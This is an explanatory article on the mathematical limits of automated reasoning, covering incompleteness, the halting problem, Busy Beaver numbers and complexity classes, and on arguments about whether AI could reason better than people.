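# The limits of automated reasoning and whether AI could reason better than people

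## What it would mean for a machine to reason better than people

Automated reasoning is the use of computers to find or check inferences, by logical search, trained models or both. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that it has limits. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any formal system free of contradiction and strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Five years later, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical procedure can sort the provable formulas of basic logic from the unprovable ones. Researchers in complexity theory, a branch of computer science, later identified problems that a computer can solve in principle but whose hardest cases would take far too long.

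Some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that AI can never reason as well as people, or can do so only by giving up something else. Others reply that the same limits apply to people. The dispute depends on a few technical ideas and on the different meanings the parties give to "better" and "people".

### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of starting statements called axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from earlier ones. The rules depend only on the form of the statements, not their meaning, so a machine can check whether each step follows. One common rule is that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule.

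Working mathematicians rarely write formal proofs. They publish arguments in ordinary language and leave routine steps to the reader. In *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) assume that mathematicians could in principle rewrite these arguments as formal proofs from an accepted set of axioms, such as those of standard set theory. They add that the theorems about the limits of automated reasoning hardly depend on the choice of axioms.

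Checking a proof is very different from finding one. A clerk or a program can check a proof by comparing each line with the rules, and the work ends at the last line. Someone looking for a proof has no guarantee that the search will end, because nobody knows at the outset how long the shortest proof is, or whether there is one. *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a jigsaw puzzle to make a related point. A glance is enough to confirm that a finished jigsaw is right, but if the picture gives no help, assembling it may take a painstaking search through all the pieces. Finding a proof is harder in one respect, because a jigsaw has a fixed number of pieces, while the length of the proof is unknown.

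### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm, which logicians also call an effective method, is a recipe that anyone could follow without thinking. The entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions: the method has a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes an error; a person could carry it out with only pencil and paper; and it demands no insight or ingenuity. The entry's standard example is the truth-table test, which checks whether a formula built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever the facts are. A person lists every combination of true and false for the simple statements and works out the formula for each one.

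This description is good enough for recognising an algorithm, but proving that a task has none requires an exact definition, because the proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied one by starting from a person doing a calculation. He replaced the person with a machine that has a finite number of internal conditions, and the person's paper with a tape of squares, each of which can hold one symbol. The number of conditions is finite because a person's memory is limited. The machine scans one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol in that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or changes to another condition. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, leaving a blank square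 after each figure.

Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates that machine. Almost every modern digital computer has this basic logical design, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A Turing machine with enough tape and time can therefore do whatever a program on such a computer does, including running a trained neural network.

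The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Nobody has proved it with mathematical certainty, because it equates an informal idea with an exact one. The main evidence is that Turing, Church and other logicians took different routes, Church's without mentioning machines, and all arrived at the same class of computable functions. The thesis is primarily about people. In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to calculate by rote, and Turing's results limit what such a person can do by following rules. Whether some physical device could do more is a separate question.

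Given unlimited time, a Turing machine can print all the theorems of a formal system by generating lists of statements one after another and keeping those that are valid proofs. The philosopher Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that, conversely, every machine corresponds to a formal system. He reasoned that a machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Listing the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules turns a record of what the machine did into a proof. Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, so Lucas needed this step to apply it to machines.

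### Problems and instances

The German word in Turing's title means "decision problem", which in this field is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions. Each question in the family is called an instance. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of the decision problem "Given any whole number, is it prime?"

Settling the instance requires only the answer, which is no because 91 is 7 times 13, but solving the decision problem requires a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every number. Dividing the number by each smaller number greater than 1 would work, but it is far too slow for long numbers. According to *Computational Complexity Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians published a primality algorithm in 2004 whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits, which makes the problem feasible by the usual standard.

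The theorems about limits concern families of questions. An undecidable problem is one for which no algorithm gives the right answer to every instance in finite time. A single question cannot be undecidable in this sense. A program that prints "no" and stops gives the right answer for 91, and for any other yes-or-no question either that program or one that prints "yes" is correct, even if nobody can tell which. So a person or a machine can answer a famous question from an undecidable family without contradicting the theorems. Similarly, complexity theorists usually rate a problem by its worst case, the hardest instance of a given size, and that rating alone doesn't show how hard a particular instance is.

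Dean and Naibo treat finding proofs as a decision problem too: "given a statement, does it follow from these axioms?" Like primality, this problem has infinitely many instances. On this view, an open question in mathematics is an instance that nobody has answered yet.

### Four meanings of "exceeds human reasoning"

A machine might exceed human reasoning by being faster on the same problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an extreme case of this "speed superintelligence". *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes it as a system that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but is far faster. Or the machine might be right more often. That is a claim about averages, and it depends on who chose the questions, because a system can make fewer errors than people on one set and more on another.

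A machine might also reason better than people in the sense that it solves problems no person has solved. An automated theorem prover did this as early as the 1990s, when it settled the Robbins problem, an open question about the algebra of logic. One such success is enough to meet this standard, but it doesn't show how well the machine would do on other problems.

The remaining meaning is that the machine is at least as good as people on every instance. The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) base their definition of a human-level reasoner on this meaning in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. If some person has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system must have a nonzero chance of solving that instance too. They compare this with better-known definitions. Bostrom's superintelligence greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains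 of interest, and the highest level in a scheme by Morris and colleagues outperforms every human on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Panigrahy and Sharan's system need not outperform anybody, but it fails their definition if there is even one instance that a person can solve and it never can.

Being at least as good as a person on every instance is a much stronger demand than being faster or more often right. Suppose that a machine and a person each attempt the same thousand problems. The machine solves 990 of them in minutes. The person takes years to solve 300, including five of the ten that the machine could not solve. The machine is faster and far more often right, but neither is at least as good as the other on every problem, because the machine solved 695 that the person could not and the person solved five that the machine could not. Speed and accuracy can each rank any two reasoners,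 apart from ties, but this stronger standard may not rank them at all.

Panigrahy and Sharan defend the strict standard with chess. If most players could prove the right result in certain positions without much trouble, and a supposedly human-level system struggled with those positions, it would be missing some part of human thinking. They note that advanced chess engines still misjudged some positions that human experts find fairly easy. But engines with that weakness were beating every human player, so the standard leaves out overall playing strength. Few mathematicians would meet the standard, since nearly all of them fail to prove something that a colleague can. The definition is also lax in one respect, because a coin toss has some chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly. It is meaningful only when combined with Panigrahy and Sharan's separate requirement that the system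 never give a wrong answer.

Lucas granted that machines would outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question they cannot answer niggling, even trivial. He wanted to know whether minds and machines are the same, and one thing that a mind can do and a machine cannot is enough to show that they are not. Whether AI will do better science than people is a separate question.

### Which people?

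The comparison also needs to account for human limits. Real people have limited memories and lifespans, and they make mistakes. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* observes that these limits hold whether cognition happens in the brain alone or also involves the rest of the body and its surroundings.

The community of people with paper and computers is a much stronger reasoner. Its members correct one another and can build on proofs by people long dead. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are numbers of around 400 digits whose prime factors nobody knows, and it is highly unlikely that anyone could find them with any combination of the computers and algorithms available when the entry appeared. A machine can never reason better than this community if the community may use the machine.

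An idealised reasoner has unlimited time and memory and never makes mistakes. No such reasoner exists, but the theory of algorithms assumes one. When logicians say that a person could carry out a method "in principle", they ignore limits on attention, lifespan and paper. In the truth-table test, for example, each additional simple statement doubles the number of rows, so a formula with 60 of them needs about a billion billion rows. An idealised clerk could finish the table, but a real one writing a row a second would need longer than the universe has existed.

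A Turing machine is idealised in the same way, since its tape never runs out, unlike the memory of any real computer. A fair comparison therefore idealises both the person and the machine, or neither. It is easy to idealise only the person without noticing, by crediting people with everything they could see in principle and machines only with what some program has done so far.

### The form of the arguments

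The arguments that mathematical limits keep machines from surpassing people have, broadly, this form:

1. A limit binds every machine.
2. People escape the limit, or the limit prevents machines from reaching what people can do.
3. So machines cannot surpass people.

The theorems of logic and computer science support the claim about machines, but the claim about people needs separate support. Looking back on the debate in *Minds, Machines, and Gödel*, Lucas (1996) acknowledges that Turing's theorem suggests there is something no computer can do, but not that human minds can do it.

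For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a statement that the machine cannot prove. Lucas argues that a person can see that the statement is true, and the physicist Roger Penrose later took up another version of this argument. If the argument is right, according to *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the human mind is not a computer, and nobody can build a machine with all human cognitive abilities.

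Panigrahy and Sharan prove a theorem about AI systems that are accurate, meaning that they may decline to answer but never answer wrongly, and trusted, meaning that their users assume this accuracy. For any such system, they construct a task that the users can solve and the system cannot. The argument depends on the every-instance meaning of "human-level" and on the assumption of accuracy, which the users take as a premise in their own proof. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to separate people from every AI system.

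Another argument is that engineers cannot reproduce the mind even if it is a computer. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who has flawless data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. They present a proof that the engineer's task is intractable: in the worst case, finding a program that picks human-like behaviour even slightly more often than chance would take infeasibly long. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the proof depends on letting the data follow any pattern that a computer could efficiently generate, not only the patterns found in human behaviour.

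Dean and Naibo argue that settling open questions in mathematics will stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people, and that advances in AI will therefore not make it routine. This conclusion is weaker than the others, since some may still be much better at a task that is hard for everyone. It depends on the premise that the difficulty of the whole decision problem, with its infinitely many instances, is a good measure of the difficulty of the particular questions mathematicians try to answer.

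## What undecidability and incompleteness prove

No computer program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Most of the theorems behind the claim that some limit applies to every machine follow from this fact.

### The halting theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, for example because they keep repeating the same steps. The halting problem is the decision problem "Given a program and an input, will the program ever stop?" Turing's 1936 paper contains the essential argument that no algorithm solves it. His version concerned machines that print digits for ever, and later logicians recast it in terms of stopping. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, outlines the modern proof, which goes like this:

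1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect predictor. Given the text of any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Write a new program, Contrary, whose input is the text of a program. Contrary first runs the predictor to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
3. Contrary then does the opposite. If the predictor outputs "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the predictor outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
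4. Now run Contrary on its own text. The predictor has to forecast the very run that is under way. If it outputs "stops", Contrary loops. If it outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Either way the forecast is wrong.
5. This contradicts the first step, so no perfect predictor exists.

The proof makes no assumptions about the predictor's speed, memory or method, so it still applies if the predictor runs on a faster computer or is trained rather than written by hand.

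The proof also shows where any actual candidate fails. Suppose a predictor never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. Both "stops" and "runs for ever" would be wrong about Contrary, so the predictor never answers, and Contrary waits for ever at step 2. Contrary therefore never stops, but the predictor can't report this. Gödel's theorem has the same structure.

### Searches that may never end

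In principle, anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But a program that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow or never. Logicians call the halting problem semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no".

Provability works the same way. Listing all the proofs in a formal system eventually turns up a proof of a given statement if one exists, but if none exists, the search may never end.

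No algorithm can fix this by setting a time limit for each program. If it could calculate how many steps to wait before it was safe to give up, running the program for that many steps would solve the halting problem. A second procedure that confirms every "no" is also impossible, because running it alongside the one that confirms every "yes" would always produce an answer and so solve the halting problem.

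An individual "no" may still have a short proof, as it can with polynomial equations. In the tenth problem on his 1900 list, the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such algorithm exists. Zhang explains that for every program there is an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops, so a method for all equations would solve the halting problem.

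For decades nobody knew whether the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 had a solution in whole numbers, which may be negative. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one by a huge computer search, and each of its three numbers has 17 digits. With 4 in place of 42, the equation has no solution. A search could never prove this, because there would always be larger numbers to try, but a short argument does. Every cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of those remainders add up to 4 or to 4 more than a multiple of 9.

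### Logic and the behaviour of programs

First-order logic is the basic logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". No algorithm can decide which of its formulas are provable, and the proof of this starts by translating programs into formulas. Each program becomes a formula of the form "If a machine starts in this position and follows these rules, then at some time it stops", with the program's starting position and rules filled in.

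If the program stops after 50 steps, a proof can derive the program's state after each step, up to the stop, so the formula is provable. Conversely, a provable formula of first-order logic is true under every interpretation of its symbols, including the intended one. Under that interpretation the "if" part correctly describes the program, so the program stops. The formula is therefore provable exactly when the program stops, and an algorithm that decided provability would also decide halting. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

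Similar translations work for nearly every question about what programs do. In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice considered properties that depend only on a program's outputs for each input, not on its code. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether it has the property.

No program can perfectly check whether other programs output 0 on every input, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts, one could write a new program that runs the original, ignores the result, and then outputs 0. The new program outputs 0 on every input exactly when the original halts, so the checker would give the answer. The theorem does not cover questions such as "Does this program stop within a million steps?", which anyone can answer by running the program for that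 many steps.

Zhang adds an example about explanation that uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm computes this length for every string. An AI system may find a very short program that prints some data, but it can't always confirm that the program is the shortest, because a shorter one may still be running with no sign of whether it will ever print the data.

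### Why arithmetic is incomplete

Statements about whole numbers can describe programs. Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, and the same method can code the complete record of a program's run as a number. The statement "this program stops" then becomes "some number codes a complete run of this program that ends with the program stopping". A machine can check whether a given number codes such a run.

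If a machine can check whether any given number has property P, logicians call "some number has property P" an existential arithmetic statement, or Σ1, and "every number has property P" a universal arithmetic statement, or Π1. So "this program stops" is existential, and "this program never stops" is universal.

A formal system yields a predictor if a machine can list its axioms, it can express these statements, and it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Given a program and an input, the predictor searches the system's theorems for either "it stops" or "it never stops" and outputs whichever it finds. The predictor is never wrong, because the system is sound. But a predictor that is never wrong gives no answer about its own version of Contrary. The system therefore proves neither that Contrary stops nor that it never stops, which makes the system incomplete. Contrary waits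 for the predictor's answer, which never comes, so "Contrary never stops" is a true statement that the system can't prove.

Gödel's own theorems, published in 1931, replace soundness with weaker conditions. The first applies to any formal system whose axioms a machine can list and which proves the elementary facts about addition and multiplication. For each such system, Gödel constructed a statement, now known as its Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove its Gödel sentence.

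To show that the system can't refute the sentence either, Gödel assumed ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. An ω-consistent system never proves "some number has property P" while also proving separately, for each number, that it lacks P. He needed this assumption because a consistent system can prove false existential statements. It might prove that a proof of its Gödel sentence exists, even though none does, without proving a contradiction about any particular number.

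In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by changing the sentence. With all the system's proofs arranged in a single list, Rosser's sentence amounts to "for any proof of this statement, an earlier proof in the list refutes it". If a consistent system proved this sentence, none of the finitely many earlier proofs would refute it. The system could verify this by checking each one, so it would also prove that the sentence is false, which is a contradiction. If a consistent system instead refuted the sentence, none of the proofs up to that refutation would prove it. The system could check this too, and so prove that any proof of the sentence must come later in the list than the refutation. That is what the sentence states, so the system would also prove the sentence, again a contradiction. This establishes the Gödel–Rosser theorem, that every consistent system that meets the two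 requirements leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable.

Gödel's second theorem requires a little more arithmetic, including some proof by induction. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, has more than enough. If such a system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, written in the standard way as "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". This is because the system can prove the first half of Gödel's argument, "if this system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence has no proof". The second part of that statement is the Gödel sentence itself, so if the system also proved its own consistency, it would prove its Gödel sentence, which a consistent system can't do.

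Popular accounts often simplify these conditions. *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes the theorems as applying to any finite set of axioms, but they also apply to infinite sets that a machine can list, such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is both consistent and complete, which is possible only because no machine can list it. Gödel's theorem also doesn't apply to some weaker theories. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that answers every question in the elementary theory of the real numbers, which includes much of school geometry. That theory has addition and multiplication, but it can't define the set of whole numbers, so it can't express statements about programs.

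### The Busy Beaver function

These proofs show that hard instances exist, but they don't show how small those instances can be. The hard instances might all have been enormous programs that nobody would ever write. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a game that lets people look for them among very small programs.

A Turing machine has a fixed number of conditions, or "states". Among machines that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of 0s, some stop and some run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any such machine with n states takes before stopping. BB(2) is six, and one of the two-state machines that takes six steps leaves four 1s in a row.

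For each n, the number of machines with n states is finite. The computer scientist Aaronson gives it as (4n + 1)^(2n) in a survey of the subject. Each state needs one rule for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1, so a machine has 2n rules. Each rule either stops the machine or specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of n states to enter, so it has 4n + 1 options.

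| States | Possible machines | BB(n) | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | Radó |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | Radó |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 | Lin and Radó |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 | Brady |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 | The bbchallenge collaboration |

No algorithm computes BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether an n-state machine stops by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that never stops. An algorithm that computed an upper bound on BB(n) would also be enough, so BB(n) eventually outgrows every function that an algorithm can compute.

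In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the record. An online group whose members mostly had no academic affiliation proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof works.

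The group cut the 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789 by skipping those that differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. They then applied a series of programs called deciders, each of which determines whether some of the machines ever stop and leaves the rest undecided. The simplest runs a machine for up to 130 steps and checks whether it stops or falls into a recognisable loop. This settled about 97 per cent of them. Most of the other deciders look for a set of tape patterns that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. Finding such a set gives a finite proof that the machine runs for ever.

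The deciders could not settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. A contributor with the username mxdys assembled the whole argument in the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the Coq proof was written without AI code completion.

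The six-state case is harder because it includes Antihydra, a machine the group identified in 2024 whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem about a sequence of numbers. The sequence starts at 8, and each number after that is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down if necessary, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra stops if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this will never happen, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance at less than 1 in 10 to the power 200 million. But that is an estimate from a probabilistic model, and a proof looks very hard because the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a difficult question about a similar rule. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* therefore describes solving a Collatz-like problem as a necessary step towards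 finding BB(6).

The machines that do stop are also a problem. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that runs for more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reported that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

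When Blanchard and colleagues wrote, about 1,200 of roughly 33 billion six-state machines remained undecided, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records another large drop in that number in February 2026. The group predicts, half in jest, that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). Such predictions have a poor record, since Radó thought the four-state case hopeless in 1963 and Brady was wrong about the five-state case. This one has a better basis because it rests on a particular problem that somebody would have to solve.

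### A small machine that set theory cannot settle

For any given consistent set of axioms, there is some machine that never stops but that the axioms can't prove never stops. Most mathematicians accept Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) as the foundation of their subject, usually with the axiom of choice added, which makes no difference to which machines the theory can prove never stop. For ZF, one such machine lists every proof in the theory and stops only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF can't prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

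The first explicit machine that ZF can't settle, which Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built in 2016, had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the improvements since then. Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025, and the record stood for more than a year. In September 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematical social network Mathstodon, suggested that AI companies should spend money on shrinking the machine. The next month four people halved it in ten days:

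| Date in October 2026 | States | Who found it, and AI used |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 | 254 | "Mira", using ChatGPT; Ketchersid formalised it with Claude |
| 19 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT; formalised with GPT and Claude |
| 21 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov; formalised with Claude |

ZF therefore can't prove the value of BB(215), assuming that everything it proves is true. It can prove the value of BB(5), so the smallest Busy Beaver number whose value it can't prove is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson conjectures that it is no higher than BB(20). The AI systems helped to locate this limit more precisely, but they didn't get round it.

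AI systems had made less progress on the Busy Beaver values themselves as of February, when a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, fell just short of proving the value of BB(4). Blanchard and colleagues suggest using the Busy Beaver game as a benchmark for machine intelligence because its problems range from trivial to nearly impossible.

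### What the theorems leave open

No algorithm solves the halting problem for all programs, but one exists for any finite set of them. Since 2024, anybody can decide whether a five-state Turing machine halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps, because a machine that hasn't halted by then never will. The same method works for 215-state machines if the program contains the correct value of BB(215), the largest number of steps such a machine can take before halting. That program exists, but ZF can't prove which program it is.

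There is also no program that every predictor gets wrong. The predictor inside Contrary gets Contrary wrong, but adding a line to it with the right answer about Contrary gives a new predictor that gets Contrary right. The new predictor is wrong about a new version of Contrary that contains it, and the same fix and the same failure can be repeated without end.

Unprovability is also relative to a system. ZF proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove itself. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a 192-state machine in November 2026 that stops only if New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it can't prove that this machine never stops. ZF can, because it is the stronger theory and proves that New Foundations is consistent, so the machine does not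 beat the record of 215 states for ZF.

A proof that a formal system can't settle a question sometimes answers the question. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, a simple calculation with one number would refute it, and that calculation could be carried out in Peano arithmetic. So a proof that the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted in Peano arithmetic would show that it has no counterexample and is therefore true.

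The continuum hypothesis is a different kind of unprovable statement. It says that there is no infinity between the infinity of the whole numbers and the larger infinity of the real numbers. Bischoff (2026) explains in *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven* that the usual axioms of set theory can't settle it. Mathematicians know of axioms they could add that would make it true and others that would make it false. No calculation can decide between these additions, so the difficulty is finding a good reason to accept one over the other.

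### Adding axioms for ever

If every system has gaps, an obvious response is to keep filling them. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent to Peano arithmetic gives a stronger system, but the new system can't prove its own consistency. That statement can be added as another axiom, and so on. After infinitely many steps, the axioms from all of them can be pooled into one system, which still can't prove its own consistency, so the process continues. Mathematicians number the steps with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the infinite. The first pooled system is stage ω, and adding the statement that it is consistent gives stage ω + 1.

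Turing studied these sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, and found that every true universal arithmetic statement has a proof by stage ω + 1. This result depends on how one describes stage ω, so it is not an escape from incompleteness. The description has to include a program that lists the systems in the pool, and many programs produce the same list.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it can be proved this way by choosing a program that checks even numbers while it lists the earlier stages. The program lists them in the normal way unless it finds a counterexample, in which case it adds stage ω + 1 itself to the pool. The pooled system would then contain an axiom asserting its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be carried out in stage ω + 1, which has an axiom that the pooled system is consistent. Stage ω + 1 therefore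 proves that there is no counterexample.

But the method doesn't help determine whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, the program lists the ordinary stages, as it should. If it is false, stage ω + 1 is inconsistent and proves the conjecture anyway. Knowing that the program is safe to use therefore requires already knowing that the conjecture is true.

In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result to all true statements of arithmetic, not just the universal ones. At each step he added a principle stronger than the statement that the previous system is consistent: if the previous system proves of each number separately that it has some property, then every number has it. Every true statement of arithmetic then has a proof at some stage, and a single path through the stages can contain proofs of them all.

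No algorithm can list the stages along that path. If one could, a machine could list everything provable at any of them. Those statements together form a sound and complete theory of arithmetic, which no machine can list. Although each step is mechanical, no algorithm can choose the right descriptions at all the infinite stages.

### The claim that AI will never surpass people

In September 2026 several news sites presented the halting theorem as proof of AI's limits. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026) relays a report by the Ukrainian agency RBC-Ukraine. That report draws on an article from the French popular-science site Futura. The article's URL includes the words "why AI will never surpass us".

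InternetUA argues that the halting theorem would apply to an artificial general intelligence because it would be a computing system, so no increase in computing power would let it solve every problem. In its view, this refutes the idea, which it associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that self-teaching machines will eventually solve everything. It also cites Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees that it will behave safely in all conditions.

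No machine will be able to solve every problem. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. For example, the Busy Beaver group proved in Coq that their deciders never give a wrong answer, whatever machine they are run on. A similar proof for a large AI system may be too hard in practice, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is.

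The conclusion that "AI will never surpass us" needs a further premise, that people can do something no algorithm can, such as tell for every program whether it stops. Lucas and Penrose argue for this premise, but InternetUA does not. Without it, machines could surpass people at every problem that either can solve and still leave infinitely many unsolved. Turing pointed out this gap in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), replying that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines.

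## Combinatorial explosion and problems solvable only in principle

Some decision problems have an algorithm that always gives the right answer but takes too long to use. The truth-table test, for example, needs 2^n rows for a formula built from n simple statements, or variables. In a combinatorial explosion like this, the number of cases rises so fast that modest increases in the size of a problem make it impractical for any computer to check them all.

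Faster computers make little difference. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. If a computer can check a table for 40 variables in an afternoon, one a million times faster can check a table for about 60 in the same time.

### A physical limit on brute-force search

The physicist Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many elementary operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. He started from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with energy E above its lowest state can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. Applying this limit to the energy of all that matter, over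 the age of the universe, gives about 10^120 operations.

That number is close to 2^399. If checking each row takes at least one operation, a computer made from all that matter would still not have finished a truth table for 400 variables. The estimate is rough, but a thousandfold error would move the limit by only ten variables. Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed no more than 2 × 10^31 operations in total, enough for about 104 variables.

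This limit applies only to machines that check every row. A formula of the form "A and not A and ..." is false on every row, however many variables come after the dots, and anyone can see this without a table. How much the limit matters therefore depends on how often a method can avoid the search.

### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains every decision problem that has such an algorithm, including the problem of deciding whether a number is prime.

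The class NP contains every decision problem whose "yes" answers have evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer almost no time. But nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

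Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true on at least one row of its truth table, is also in NP, because such a row is easily checked evidence for a "yes". In the class coNP, every "no" has evidence that is easy to check. One example is deciding whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true on every row. A single row on which the formula is false proves that it isn't a tautology, but nobody knows of evidence for a "yes" that is always short. The halting problem has a similar asymmetry, because running a program can confirm that it stops but not that it never will.

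A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every other problem in NP into it. Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently soon afterwards, proved that satisfiability is NP-complete. The proof of the Cook–Levin theorem translates the run of a checking program into a formula:

1. Take any problem in NP. A Turing machine can check the evidence for a "yes" within some known number of steps, T.
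2. Introduce a variable for every claim of the form "at step t, square s contains this symbol", and others for the machine's position and internal condition. The machine can reach only about T squares in T steps, so the number of variables is roughly proportional to T².
3. Write a formula that is true exactly when these variables describe a run that starts with the given instance, follows the machine's rules at every step and ends in acceptance. The formula leaves open what the squares for the evidence contain.
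4. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when some piece of evidence would pass the check.

Church and Turing translated programs into first-order logic in much the same way. A time limit makes a program's run finite, so "and", "or" and "not" are enough to describe it.

A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. The same is true of every NP-complete problem, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. Researchers have since found tens of thousands of these problems, according to Computational Complexity, including deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match.

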